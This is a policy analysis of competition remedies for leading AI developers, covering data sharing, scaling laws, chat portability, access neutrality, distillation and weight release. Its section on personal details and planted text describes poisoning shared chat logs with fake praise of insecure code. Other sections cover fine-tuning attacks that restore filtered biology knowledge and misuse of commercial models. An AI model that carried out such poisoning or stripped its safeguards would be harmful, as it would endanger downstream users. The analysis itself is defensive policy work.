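Newcomers lack some kinds of data much more than others. Public web text is the easiest to get. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models mainly on 500 billion tokens from DCLM, a free collection of web text. A leading developer's own collection could still save a newcomer a lot of work, because cleaning and selecting text takes skill and many trial runs.

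Licensed books and newspaper archives are harder to get, because a start-up can rarely match what OpenAI or Amazon pays publishers.

Newcomers have few user conversations of their own, but they can download other people's. WildChat, a public dataset, contains more than a million conversations with ChatGPT, though that is a tiny fraction of what OpenAI collects.

Specialist data, such as hospital records or unpublished laboratory results, often belongs to organisations outside the AI industry. The leading AI developers may lack it too, and a law that applied only to AI companies would not make those organisations share it. *Clarifying Trinko as Precedent in EHR and AI Memory Duty to Deal* (Abrams, 2025) describes a dispute over health records involving Epic Systems, which has about 60% of the market for record software in large hospitals. In April 2024 Epic cut off several customers of Particle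 Health, a start-up that passes records on to other firms, and Particle sued under competition law that September. An industry body settled the original dispute in October, with penalties for Particle.

### Why more text helps less and less

In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They summarised the results in a formula, known as a scaling law:

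*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᵇ

*L* is the loss, which measures how badly the trained model predicts the next token, so lower is better. *N* is the number of weights in the model, and *D* is the number of tokens in its training text. *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict language perfectly. The researchers estimated the other four symbols, which are constants, from their results. *A* and *B* set how much a limited model size and limited text add to the loss, and the exponents *a* and *b* set how quickly those additions shrink as *N* and *D* grow.

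Hoffmann and colleagues estimate *b* at 0.28, so doubling the text multiplies the data term, *B*/*D*ᵇ, by 2 to the power of −0.28, or about 0.82. This cuts the term by about 18% and leaves the other two unchanged.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later checked this estimate by recovering 240 of the original results from the coloured dots in a published chart. They found that the software used to fit the formula had stopped too early, which the original team confirmed. Their own estimate of *b* is 0.37, so each doubling cuts the data term by about 22%. With their constants, a model with 70 billion weights would have these losses:

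| Training text | Data term | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 140 billion tokens | 0.175 | 2.073 |
| 280 billion tokens | 0.135 | 2.034 |
| 1.4 trillion tokens | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| 2.8 trillion tokens | 0.058 | 1.957 |

The first doubling lowers the loss by 0.039 and the second by only 0.017, although the second takes ten times as much new text. A firm with very little text would therefore gain most from sharing, but it can already get hundreds of billions of tokens from free collections. Training on twice as much text also takes roughly twice the computing power, which a data mandate would not supply.

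The 2022 formula treats every token as equally useful, so it is little help in estimating how much a small set of medical records would improve a medical model. A newer formula, from *Skaling* (2026), had less than half the 2022 formula's error in one set of experiments when predicting the results of training on more text.

### Practice tasks and artificial data

Developers can also improve a model without collecting more text. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and training software rewards the attempts that succeed. A computer can check a sum or run a program, so for these tasks developers need problems and computing power more than they need users.

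Developers can also simulate users. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) wanted to train a Meta model on people's comments about its mathematics, but they had no public dataset of such conversations. They took 10,000 wrong solutions from an existing collection and had a simulated user point to the faulty step in each without giving the answer. The model then revised each solution and learned to prefer the better version. Its average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. A start-up with no customers could use the same method, though it would still depend on the people who marked the faulty steps in the original collection.

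Real conversations can improve simulated users. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) reports that chatbots are poor at playing the part of a user, and that a model trained on real users' messages is more realistic. Assistants also performed worse with this more realistic user, which suggests that easier simulations had overstated their performance. The researchers released their simulated user openly, so other developers can benefit from the conversations it was trained on without seeing them.

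### What can a rival learn from users' conversations?

People often tell a chatbot what is wrong with its answer. Jin and colleagues had an AI model sort the user messages in WildChat and found that about 27% were second attempts that included some feedback, such as a request for more detail, while only about 1% were praise.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, found a way to learn from these messages without paying anyone to label them. Suppose a user asks for a one-word answer, gets a full sentence and complains. The researchers show the model the complaint and calculate how likely it would have been to write each token of its original answer if it had known. For each token, the training signal is

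log(probability with the complaint / probability without it)

If the complaint cuts the probability of an unwanted word from 50% to 10%, the signal is log(0.1/0.5), or about −1.6, and training makes that word less likely in similar situations. A positive signal makes a word more likely.

They applied this method to 14,000 WildChat conversations with two old OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. They used the conversations to train four small open models, two from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from the Olmo family.

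| Model | Preferred answers (AlpacaEval 2.0) | Following instructions (IFEval) | Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

This is the best evidence that sharing data in bulk could pass an advantage to competitors, since conversations with one company's chatbot improved other developers' models. But most of the gains are small, and the model with the largest gain got slightly worse at hard mathematics and programming questions. The conversations were also free to download, so a mandate would have to supply something that a newcomer can't learn from WildChat, such as how people use much more capable models, and nobody has measured what that would add.

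Feedback is also hard to interpret. A person in a hurry may ask for a shorter answer without wanting every future answer to be short. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that a user's reply may justify a change only under certain conditions, or no lasting change at all. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that using the content of people's feedback helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Jin and colleagues had better results, but only after careful filtering.

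Jin and colleagues also kept only the users' messages from the ChatGPT conversations and had a Meta model write new replies. A regulator could similarly order a company to share only what its users wrote. Rivals would then learn what people want without getting the leader's answers to use for distillation. This would do little to protect privacy, though, because the users' messages hold most of the personal information.

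### Taking a chat history to another service

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Future of Personal AI* argues that lasting advantage increasingly comes from knowledge about individual users. A new chatbot can't learn from a million strangers' conversations that a particular user is vegetarian or halfway through writing a novel. Data portability addresses this directly by letting users transfer their own data to the new chatbot.

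According to *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026), Meta, like Google, accepts files of chats from other services, while Claude accepts a summary of what the old chatbot remembered. Google and Meta, two of the world's largest companies, have therefore been among the first to make switching easier, and they may win more users from OpenAI this way than any start-up does.

European law lets users move only part of the data they might want to take to another service. Article 20 of the GDPR covers data that a person "has provided". *Data Portability between Online Services* (Syrmoudis, Mager and colleagues, 2021) cites a legal analysis under which this includes what people type and perhaps what a service observes, such as their location, but not what it infers about them. On that reading, a user could demand her messages but not the profile that a chatbot has built from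 them.

Article 20 has done little for competition elsewhere. In 2020, Syrmoudis and colleagues asked 182 online services for copies of their own data. There was no working system for direct transfers, so they checked whether a person could download the data from one service and upload it to another. The most popular services gave more complete data than smaller ones, although the researchers had expected them to hand over as little as possible. The smaller services offered fewer ways to import data, even though they had the most to gain from it. The researchers found no significant evidence that the Article 20 right had made competition more equal.

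Many people also did not know about the right to data portability. *Data Portability*, from the German research institute bidt, reports a 2019 survey in which fewer than a third of 246 participants had heard of the right, while 89% knew they could have their data deleted. The participants were mostly young and highly educated, so awareness of the portability right may have been even lower in the general population.

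Mobile phone regulation is a more encouraging example. Customers who changed network used to lose their number, until regulators required companies to let them keep it. Cho, Ferreira and Telang (2013), in *The Impact of Mobile Number Portability on Price, Competition and Consumer Welfare*, estimate that this lowered prices in 15 EU countries by at least 4.15%. Chen, Syed Shah and Zhu (2025), in *Reducing Switching Costs to Promote Competition*, found a 5.4% fall in the United States, worth about $130 over a two-year contract. The American figure is less certain because all the major markets introduced the change together, leaving no similar market for comparison.

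Lyons (2009), in *Measuring the effects of mobile number portability on service prices*, compared 30 countries and found lower prices only where the rules required companies to transfer a number within five days. When transfers in Britain took 25 days on average, just 12% of residential customers who switched kept their number. After the average fell to five days, the share rose to 18% among residential customers and 80% among businesses.

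Lower prices did not necessarily make the market less concentrated. In the American study, Verizon had the best network and AT&T the worst. Both cut prices by nearly 6%, but Verizon gained 1.3 percentage points of market share while AT&T lost 4.2. If a leading developer has the best chatbot, easier switching could make that developer bigger. The developer would still be under pressure to keep improving, because its users could leave more easily.

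Chatbot records are harder to transfer than a phone number, which works the same way on every network, because the new chatbot has to interpret the old one's records. But people can try a second chatbot while keeping the first, which makes switching less daunting. A law on chat portability would probably achieve most if it required fast, direct transfers in a common format and covered what the chatbot had inferred about the user as well as the messages.

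DTI's *The path forward for AI personal data portability* (2025) recommends that companies involved in such transfers check each other's security. Users may also not want to transfer every conversation. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, has built a free tool that flags chats about health, money and other sensitive subjects before the user moves them. It runs on the user's own computer but requires installing the programming language Python first, which will put most people off.

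### A compulsory licence for copyrighted works

A separate proposal concerns books, journalism and other works that developers license from publishers. García, in the online publication *ProMarket*, worries that exclusive deals let the richest developers keep the best writing from their competitors. She expects human writing from before about 2022 to become more valuable as AI-generated text fills the web, because models trained mostly on other models' output can get steadily worse. Artificial data may avoid this problem where software can check it, as with programming exercises, but software can't check whether a newspaper article is good.

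Under García's plan, a publisher could give one developer exclusive access for a limited time, perhaps six months. After that, the publisher would have to license the material to any developer at a price set by law. To discourage exclusive deals, García would make this price somewhat less attractive to publishers than one they could negotiate in a healthy market. A publisher that signed no exclusive deals would avoid the compulsory licence.

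The mandated price would decide who benefits. OpenAI's reported deal with News Corp is worth about $50 million a year. At $45 million a year, few start-ups could afford a licence. At $5 million, more could, but News Corp would need ten customers to earn as much as before, and OpenAI could switch to the cheaper licence when its contract ended. Linking the fee to each developer's revenue would help start-ups more and avoid giving leading developers a discount.

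The plan would also let a publisher avoid the compulsory licence by offering everyone the same non-exclusive deal for $50 million a year, a price that would still shut out start-ups. The plan might mainly help well-funded developers just behind the leaders, which can afford the licences and computing power but cannot now get material that a rival has reserved.

Publishers and authors would have good reasons to object. They would lose the right to refuse a licence, which matters to a novelist who does not want a machine to imitate her, whatever the payment. A newspaper might fear that chatbots will answer questions its readers used to bring to its website. Developers also pay extra for exclusivity, so limiting it would reduce what publishers can earn even if nobody used the compulsory licence.

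American courts could make much of this unnecessary. García notes that some early rulings treated training as a "transformative" use of a work, which favours developers, although using pirated copies counted against them. If higher courts agree, a start-up may be able to buy a book and train on it without a special licence, though it would still need permission to access a publisher's private archive.

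### Personal details and planted text

A language model can memorise parts of its training data and repeat them word for word. A model trained on shared conversations might give a stranger's phone number or diagnosis to someone who typed the right prompt. Deleting the dataset afterwards would not remove what the model had memorised. Sharing adds little risk for web pages that every developer already uses, but much more for private chats that have never left one company's servers.

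Removing names and testing models before release would reduce the danger. Regulators could require both, as the European Commission did with Google's search data.

Shared data could also spread deliberate sabotage. Anyone can add text to a chatbot's logs by using it. An attacker who knew that competing companies would receive those logs could open thousands of accounts and praise a piece of insecure code in each one. Every company that trained on the data might then produce a model that recommends the code. Filters that remove rude or badly written messages would probably miss false praise that is polite and well written.

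A company that shares data has little reason to look for such tampering, since cleaning the data costs money and helps competitors. A digital fingerprint can show that nobody altered a file after delivery, but not that the original conversations were honest. Recipients would have to check the data themselves, and small firms may not have the staff.

### Hazardous biological data

Some scientific text could help people make biological weapons. Developers can filter it out before training. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtering still protects a model when an attacker has its weights. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on all the text and others on filtered versions.

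To build the filter, they had a language model pick out key terms from 24,453 documents on potentially dangerous biology. A simple program then flagged every document containing at least two of those terms, about 8% of the main dataset. The strictest filter removed all the flagged documents. A milder one used a second AI model to keep the harmless ones in the last stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training.

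The researchers measured knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as modifying viruses. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, well above the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a harder test that did not show the choices. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder test, but did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge.

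O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on 305 million tokens of text about the dangerous topics. Each attack took about 17 hours on two advanced Nvidia chips. The filtered models largely resisted these attacks, even after 10,000 training steps. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps.

Filtered models could still use information given to them in a question, and they answered well when the researchers included the summary of a relevant paper. Another safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, helped prevent this. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the paper.

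The models were small, and knowing facts about viruses is far from being able to make a weapon. Still, the experiment suggests that developers can cheaply keep such knowledge out of a model, but that anyone with the right documents can work around this. A mandate that covered a developer's whole text collection should therefore let the developer withhold what its safety filters removed. Most of that material may be public, but a file of everything the filters caught would save an attacker the work of finding it.

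Unpublished laboratory data would be more dangerous to share, since an attacker could not find it elsewhere. Regulators could restrict it to approved researchers, much as people must apply for access to the 24,453 documents that O'Brien and colleagues used. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company with a closed model could keep hazardous knowledge in a separate database and let the model retrieve it only for trusted users.

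## Would a duty to sell model access help, and how could it be misused?

A company that builds a product on someone else's AI model depends on a supplier that may also be its competitor. A duty to sell access on fair terms could protect such companies, and selling access is safer than sharing weights because the model stays on its owner's servers. But the duty would do little to bring in new model developers, and a badly written one could make it harder for the owner to cut off a dangerous customer.

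### When the supplier is also a rival

The owner of a model can refuse to serve a competing application, slow down the model's responses to it, withhold the newest version or charge so much that the application can't make a profit. The owner can also see which of its customers' products are growing and build its own versions.

*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) uses the coding tool Windsurf as its main example. In April 2025, Windsurf had annualised revenue of $100 million, and its default model was a version of Anthropic's Claude. In early May, the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy the company for about $3 billion. Less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it would cut off direct access to some Claude models. Some frustrated users moved to competing tools.

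Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". A spokesperson gave a different reason, saying that Anthropic was saving its capacity for lasting partnerships. Anthropic also sold its own coding tool, Claude Code, so it stood to gain if Windsurf got worse. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered, and a regulator would have struggled to tell too. OpenAI did not end up buying Windsurf, and by late 2025 Windsurf offered more than 20 models, including Claude.

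That list shows that application makers have some choice. Ramzanali and Rajan cite an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that Anthropic received 40% of spending on model APIs in 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. At the end of 2023 OpenAI had half, so no supplier's lead looks permanent. But Ramzanali and Rajan argue that each new leader could exploit its customers during the months it is ahead, which they compare to a "serial monopoly". The danger is probably greatest for products such as coding tools, whose users quickly notice when the best model is missing.

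### What a neutrality law would require

Ramzanali and Rajan want Congress to require "AI neutrality". The idea comes from net neutrality, the principle that broadband companies should not favour some internet traffic over the rest. Their draft law would ban "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" between similar customers in price, speed, reliability and access to new versions. The developer's own applications and the companies it has invested in would count as customers.

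The developer could not give its own products priority when computing power is short, charge customers for switching to another model, or use confidential information about customers' products to compete with them. It would have to publish its prices and its policies on refusing service. It could still charge more for faster or better service, as long as it made the same offer to similar customers.

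Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, point out that American law has long required railways and telephone companies to serve customers without discrimination. Wheeler used to head the US telecoms regulator.

The draft rule sets no minimum company size, so a ten-person start-up that sells access to a small model would have the same duties as OpenAI. Lawmakers could easily fix that. Deciding which customers are similar would be harder. Ramzanali and Rajan say their rule would have stopped Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf. If OpenAI's planned purchase of Windsurf had gone through, Anthropic might have had to supply its best models to a subsidiary of its main competitor.

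### What competition law already requires

In the United States, even a monopolist can usually choose its customers. The Supreme Court set out the limits of that freedom in *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Trinko* (Scalia, 2004). A 1996 law required Verizon to share its telephone network with competitors, and regulators had fined it for handling their orders badly. A customer of one competitor sued, arguing that Verizon had also broken competition law, but the Court disagreed.

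The Heritage Foundation's *Justice Scalia, Monopolization, and Economic Efficiency* quotes the opinion's main reasons. Forced sharing may discourage both sides from investing, and it makes judges act as "central planners" who set prices and terms. It may also help competitors collude, because they have to negotiate with each other.

The main exception comes from a case about Aspen ski resorts, in which a company ended a voluntary arrangement with a smaller competitor and refused to sell to it even at full retail price. The company gave up easy profits, which suggested that it expected to gain more by weakening its competitor. Scalia placed this case "at or near the outer boundary" of the law.

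Windsurf's situation looks more like Aspen than Verizon, because Anthropic had chosen to sell Claude and sold the same service to the public. But Windsurf would also have had to show that Anthropic had monopoly power or was close to having it, and American courts usually look for a market share well above 40%.

European law has become more favourable to companies seeking access. Zapata Sevilla's *General-Purpose AI Models as Essential Inputs in Downstream Markets* describes the traditional test, under which a dominant company must share something only if competitors can't do without it, a refusal would probably eliminate competition, and the company has no good reason to refuse. An application maker that can choose between Claude, GPT and Gemini would probably fail this test.

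The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025) removed the first condition for some digital platforms. Google had refused to make Android Auto, its system for showing phone apps on a car's screen, work with an app for finding charging points. Italy's competition authority fined Google more than €102 million. The Court held that such a refusal can be illegal even if the app can survive without the platform. This applies if the owner built the platform for outsiders to use and if access would make the app more attractive.

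A model's API seems to fit that description. But *Landmark Judgment in Refusal to Deal Doctrine*, a legal commentary, argues that courts should not extend the ruling beyond digital platforms and that the test for whether a company built a platform for others is uncertain. The ruling also applies only to dominant companies.

The Court allows a platform owner to refuse access that would compromise the platform's security or integrity. This exception clearly covers an app that could crash the car's display, but less clearly covers a customer who would use an AI model to attack a hospital without harming the model itself.

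### The case for a strict standard

In 2024, before the Android Auto ruling, Zapata Sevilla wanted European law to limit duties to share. Large technology companies invest in AI partly because they hope to profit from the applications. If they must share a successful model with competing applications, they have less reason to build the next one. They also need their successes to pay for failures, such as Microsoft's Windows Phone. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't show how much a duty to sell would reduce investment.

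He would find a refusal illegal only if objective evidence showed that its sole purpose was to exclude competitors. Anthropic would probably win the Windsurf dispute under this rule because it could cite its limited capacity. Most companies could find a similar reason, so the rule would protect investment but give application makers little help.

He also opposes a special law on access. In the Verizon case, existing regulation was a reason for competition courts not to intervene. In Europe, regulation can have the opposite effect, because when a law already requires access, authorities no longer have to prove that competitors can't do without it. A neutrality law could therefore also make European developers easier to sue under ordinary competition law.

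The EU has not passed such a law. The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) concluded in April that the Digital Markets Act did not need amending, although many respondents had asked for it to cover AI more fully. Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* confirms that the Commission did not add generative AI to the Act's list of services. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was among the seven companies with duties under the Act at the time.

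The Commission will still consider whether some AI services count as virtual assistants, which are already on the list. That category fits ChatGPT better than the API OpenAI sells to other companies, so application makers might gain little from that classification.

### What should access cost?

Suppose a developer sells a coding assistant for $20 a month. Running the model costs $6 a month per customer, and the rest of the application, including sales and support, costs $8. The remaining $6 goes towards training and profit. If training cost $300 million and the model stays useful for a year, the developer needs about 4.2 million customers to recover that cost.

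A competitor that wants to match the $20 price must pay for access and cover its own application costs.

| Monthly access price | Competitor's application must cost less than | Left for training and profit |
|---|---|---|
| $15 | $5 | $9 |
| $12 | $8 | $6 |
| $9 | $11 | $3 |
| $6 | $14 | $0 |

At $12, the developer earns $6 from each customer, whichever company serves them. Only competitors with application costs below the developer's $8 can enter, so this price keeps out less efficient entrants. The price also protects the developer's margin, even if much of that margin comes from a lack of competition.

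At an access price of $6, many more companies can enter, including some that would be less efficient than the developer, but they contribute nothing to the cost of training. Competition might then push the retail price down to $14, the developer's own cost without training. Customers would save $6 a month, but entrants with application costs above $8 would lose money, and nobody would be paying to train the next model. The rule for Google's search data would produce a similar result, because it bases the price mainly on the cost of sharing.

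The $15 price is a margin squeeze, because even an application as efficient as the developer's own would lose $3 per customer. A ban on discrimination might not prevent it, because the developer could also charge its own application $15 on paper. It would record a loss of $3 on the application and a profit of $9 on the model, and still make $6 overall. A regulator would need to compare the access price with the retail price. EU competition law already allows this, and according to Zapata Sevilla, an authority does not have to show that competitors can't do without the product.

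### What happened when telephone companies had to share

British broadband shows what can happen when competitors rent something they can't afford to build. BT, the former state telephone monopoly, owned copper lines to homes across the country, and regulators let competitors use them. A competitor could resell a connection that BT still ran (bit-stream access), or it could put its own equipment in BT's local exchange, at a cost of around £100,000 per exchange, and take control of the customer's line (local loop unbundling).

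Bit-stream resembles API access, because the owner still runs the technology. Unbundling is more like running a copy of the weights.

Nardotto, Valletti and Verboven (2014), in *Unbundling the incumbent*, followed BT's 5,587 local exchanges from the end of 2005 to the end of 2009.

| Share of UK broadband customers | End of 2005 | End of 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| BT's own retail business | 26% | 24.7% |
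| Competitors reselling BT's connections | 41% | 15.3% |
| Competitors using unbundled lines | 2.2% | 37.7% |
| Cable | 30.8% | 22.4% |

Most of the growth in unbundling replaced reselling. The combined market share of companies that relied on BT's lines rose from 43% to 53%. BT's own share fell by only about one percentage point, while the share of cable, the one large competitor with its own network, fell by more than eight. Cable still gained customers because the market was growing. These totals can't show what would have happened without unbundling.

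The effect on quality was clearer. Nardotto and colleagues analysed more than 900,000 speed tests from 2009, allowing for differences such as the customer's distance from the exchange. Companies with their own equipment provided connections about 19% faster than BT's, while resellers' connections were about 17% slower. The resellers may have had trouble coordinating with BT, and some alleged that BT slowed their connections on purpose. BT's own customers did not get faster connections where competitors had moved in.

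Unbundling also helped broadband spread faster at first, but by 2009 it no longer increased the number of users. Competition from cable had a larger and more lasting effect. The study had no data on prices, so it couldn't measure how much customers gained overall.

The quality gains came from companies that controlled their own equipment, which is discouraging for AI because API customers are more like the resellers. Many British resellers later invested in their own equipment, but they could do so one exchange at a time. An application maker that wants to train a leading model needs hundreds of millions of dollars, although it could adapt an open-weight model for less.

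The evidence on investment is mixed. Competitors spent money on equipment, but the study did not measure whether BT would have built a better network sooner without the duty. In 2003, American regulators removed the duty to share new broadband networks. BT's copper lines were decades old, whereas AI developers must keep replacing their models. An access price that discouraged investment would therefore do damage sooner in AI.

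BT's case also suggests that a neutrality law might work better if developers had to run their model and application businesses separately. Competitors repeatedly accused BT of discrimination until 2005, when it separated the divisions that rented out lines from the one that served households. According to Nardotto and colleagues, nobody had submitted such a complaint since.

### Many products, the same few models

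If a duty to sell access led to 100 successful new coding tools, the market for coding tools would become less concentrated. But if the new tools all bought from the existing developers in the same proportions as before, the market for models would stay just as concentrated. Its HHI would still be about 2,800 on Menlo's figures, which also give Meta 8%.

More competition between applications is still valuable. A hospital may care more about having several good tools for writing patient notes than about who trained the models behind them. A ban on switching fees would also help smaller developers win customers from the leaders. But application makers often support several models partly to protect themselves against being cut off. If they were guaranteed access to the best one, some might stop supporting the others.

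### How a duty to serve could weaken safeguards

Developers can monitor use of their models through an API, but this does not stop all misuse. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that used a commercially available model to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets in late 2025. The developer can at least end an attacker's access once it detects the misuse.

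The effects of a duty to sell model access would depend largely on how sure a developer had to be of wrongdoing before suspending a customer. Suppose that 10 of a developer's 10,000 business customers are criminals. Its software correctly flags nine of them but also flags 1% of the honest customers, or about 100 companies, so only about 8% of the flagged customers are criminals. If the law required the developer to show that a customer was probably guilty before suspending it, a flag alone would not be enough. If the developer could suspend every flagged customer without any right of appeal, about 100 honest companies would lose a service they may depend on, and some of them might be the developer's competitors.

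Fear of lawsuits could also make a developer hesitate to refuse a customer it suspects of misuse. Ramzanali and Rajan want exceptions for misuse, but their draft does not clearly provide any. It states that nothing in the law requires a developer to "protect against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal activity". Read literally, this excuses a developer that does nothing about misuse, but does not permit one to refuse a customer because of it. The draft bans only unreasonable discrimination, so a court would probably accept a refusal backed by strong evidence, but a developer with only a suspicion could not be sure.

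The same uncertainty arises when a developer offers models with different levels of safeguards. The developer might offer a version with fewer restrictions to established security companies but refuse it to a new one. The new company could argue that it does the same work and deserves the same version.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation is cheap compared with training a leading model. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, a million 500-token questions with 1,000-token answers would cost about $44,000. The buyer still needs a model to train and the computing power to train it, but the price of access is no real obstacle. To prevent distillation, developers rely mainly on contracts that ban it and on detecting customers who break them.

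In *Cut Off*, the policy writer Leicht refers to multiple reports that distillation explains part of the success of developers six to nine months behind the leaders, such as China's DeepSeek, but he does not estimate how much. He argues that leading developers can't keep investing if they have only about six months to recover their costs before someone copies the model. In the pricing example, cutting that time from a year to six months would double the number of customers needed, to about 8.3 million. He expects developers to respond with stricter identity checks and narrower access, although some of their employees think better monitoring would be enough.

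Distillation also makes the market for models more competitive, which is the aim of an access mandate. If a regulator let developers ban it, the ban would protect their lead as well as their investment. Outlawing such bans would help competitors catch up, but would also spread abilities to models that the original developer can't monitor. The new model may lack the original's safeguards, since its maker can leave the refusals out of the training data. If the maker then publishes the weights, nobody can withdraw them.

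A neutrality law could protect application makers while still letting developers forbid distillation, the use of their models' answers to train other models. In practice, ordinary customers and distillers would be hard to tell apart, because one company can be both. For example, the maker of a coding tool may start by sending every request to Claude, then save the answers and use them to train a cheaper model for simple tasks.

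### Who should be able to refuse?

Several events in 2026 raised the question of how much control a developer should have over who can use a powerful model. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, and gave access only to selected companies and agencies so that they could fix weaknesses in their own systems. OpenAI soon limited the release of a similar model.

Anthropic had a good safety reason to restrict the release, because an attacker with the same model could have used those weaknesses first. But the choice of partners gave some companies a commercial advantage. According to Leicht, cybersecurity start-ups and allied governments found that Anthropic's list contained only a limited selection of US-based corporations. A general duty to sell would have made the restricted release legally risky. A narrower rule could have let Anthropic limit access but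 required it to publish its criteria and hear appeals from companies it turned down.

On 12 June, the US Commerce Department then ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for all foreigners, including its own employees. RUSI reports that part of the dispute concerned a suspected way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not easily separate foreign users from American ones, so it cut off everyone.

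The government restored access to Mythos 5 for selected American organisations on 26 June and lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the order had shut out foreign security specialists who could have used the models for defence. The EU had won an offer of access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation and lost the offer days later.

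Nationality was a poor guide to who would misuse the models, and the June order blocked far more people than necessary. The order also shows that moving the decision from a company to a government does not necessarily make it more careful or less political. RUSI asks who sets the levels of access, on what published criteria, and what an excluded user can do about it. The order lacked adequate published criteria and gave excluded users no adequate recourse. The EU's AI Act is more transparent because it gives officials published powers to examine models, but those powers do not determine which customers a developer must serve.

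A developer is usually the first to see signs of abuse, so it needs to be able to suspend a customer immediately. But it should not make the final decision, especially when the customer is a competitor. An independent body could review the evidence within days and restore access if the suspicion was unfounded. Governments could set rules in advance for access to the most dangerous abilities, based on what a customer wants to do and how well it protects its systems.

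A developer might also withhold a new model from all outside customers until the model's safeguards improve. This is less suspicious than refusing one competitor, and a duty to sell should not force a developer to release a model it considers unsafe. But if the developer used the model to improve its own coding tool during the delay, competing tools would fall behind. A neutrality law would have to specify whether a developer that withholds a model from customers may still use it in its own products.

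## Would compulsory release of weights weaken the leading developers?

Compulsory release would probably lower the prices that leading developers can charge, because any company with enough chips could sell the same models. It would do less to help other companies become leaders, since they could not learn from the weights how to train the next model. Open-weight models already catch up with the best closed ones within several months, so a mandate would make a large difference only if it required release soon after launch, which is also when the developer would lose the most from it.

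### Does anyone propose it?

No government is known to have proposed requiring developers to publish the weights of their best models. The current debate is over whether to encourage or restrict open releases. An open letter published by Microsoft (2026) calls on the United States to build a strong, open AI ecosystem, and the technology news site SiliconANGLE has reported opposition to blanket bans on open-weight models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of policy in the EU, the US, China and Britain, proposes that a model's openness should depend on how safe its developer can show it to be. Xu and colleagues studied the full-openness mandate as an extreme case in a mathematical model and did not recommend it.

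The closest proposal is in *Position* (2025), by Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues at the AI company Martian. They want a law requiring each leading developer to publish a small "analog" of every leading model one to three months after launch. The analog would have between 0.5% and 5% as many weights as the original and would learn from the same data and from the original's answers. Its main purpose is to let outside researchers develop safety methods. Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an analog with 8 billion weights would cost about $93,000, and expect analogs to be too weak to replace the originals commercially.

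That may be wrong at the upper end of the range. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, so an analog of it could have 140 billion. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b has about 120 billion. It scored 141 on an index of general ability compiled by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, while GPT-5, which OpenAI launched two days later, scored 150. In early 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 8 points on average. A law that covered only "small" models might therefore force the release of some fairly strong ones.

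A mandate meant to increase competition would have to go further and cover the full models.

### What a competitor would get, and what it would lack

If a law made Anthropic publish Claude's weights, a cloud company could run Claude on its own chips and sell access for less than Anthropic does. A hospital could run it without sending patients' records to another company. A software firm could train it further on its own code, and Anthropic could not cut off the firm's access the way it did with Windsurf.

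Running a very large model takes a lot of hardware. At one byte per weight, Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 14 chips with 200 gigabytes each just to hold its weights. Serving millions of people takes many such sets of chips. Taboga (2026) reports in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that Moonshot itself had to stop accepting new subscribers for a time after the launch because demand exceeded its capacity.

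Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, points out that customers usually buy a finished service. Besides the model, it includes software that manages long tasks and recovers from errors, tools such as a web browser, a search system for current information, and promises about security and reliability. A bank may need a supplier it can hold liable, and downloading the weights does not give it one. Hosting companies can offer contracts and build much of the software, so the leaders' advantage in those areas is mostly a head start, but a good search index is much harder to copy.

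Releasing the weights would not give competitors the training data or methods. A researcher quoted by Stanford HAI calls releasing only the weights "open distribution", and ORF Middle East, a think tank, notes that open-weight developers also keep their reward systems private. To build a much better successor to Claude, a competitor would have to work out a training method and pay for the training. A mandate could in principle also cover data and training recipes, which Nvidia publishes for some of its Nemotron models, but that would take much more from the developer.

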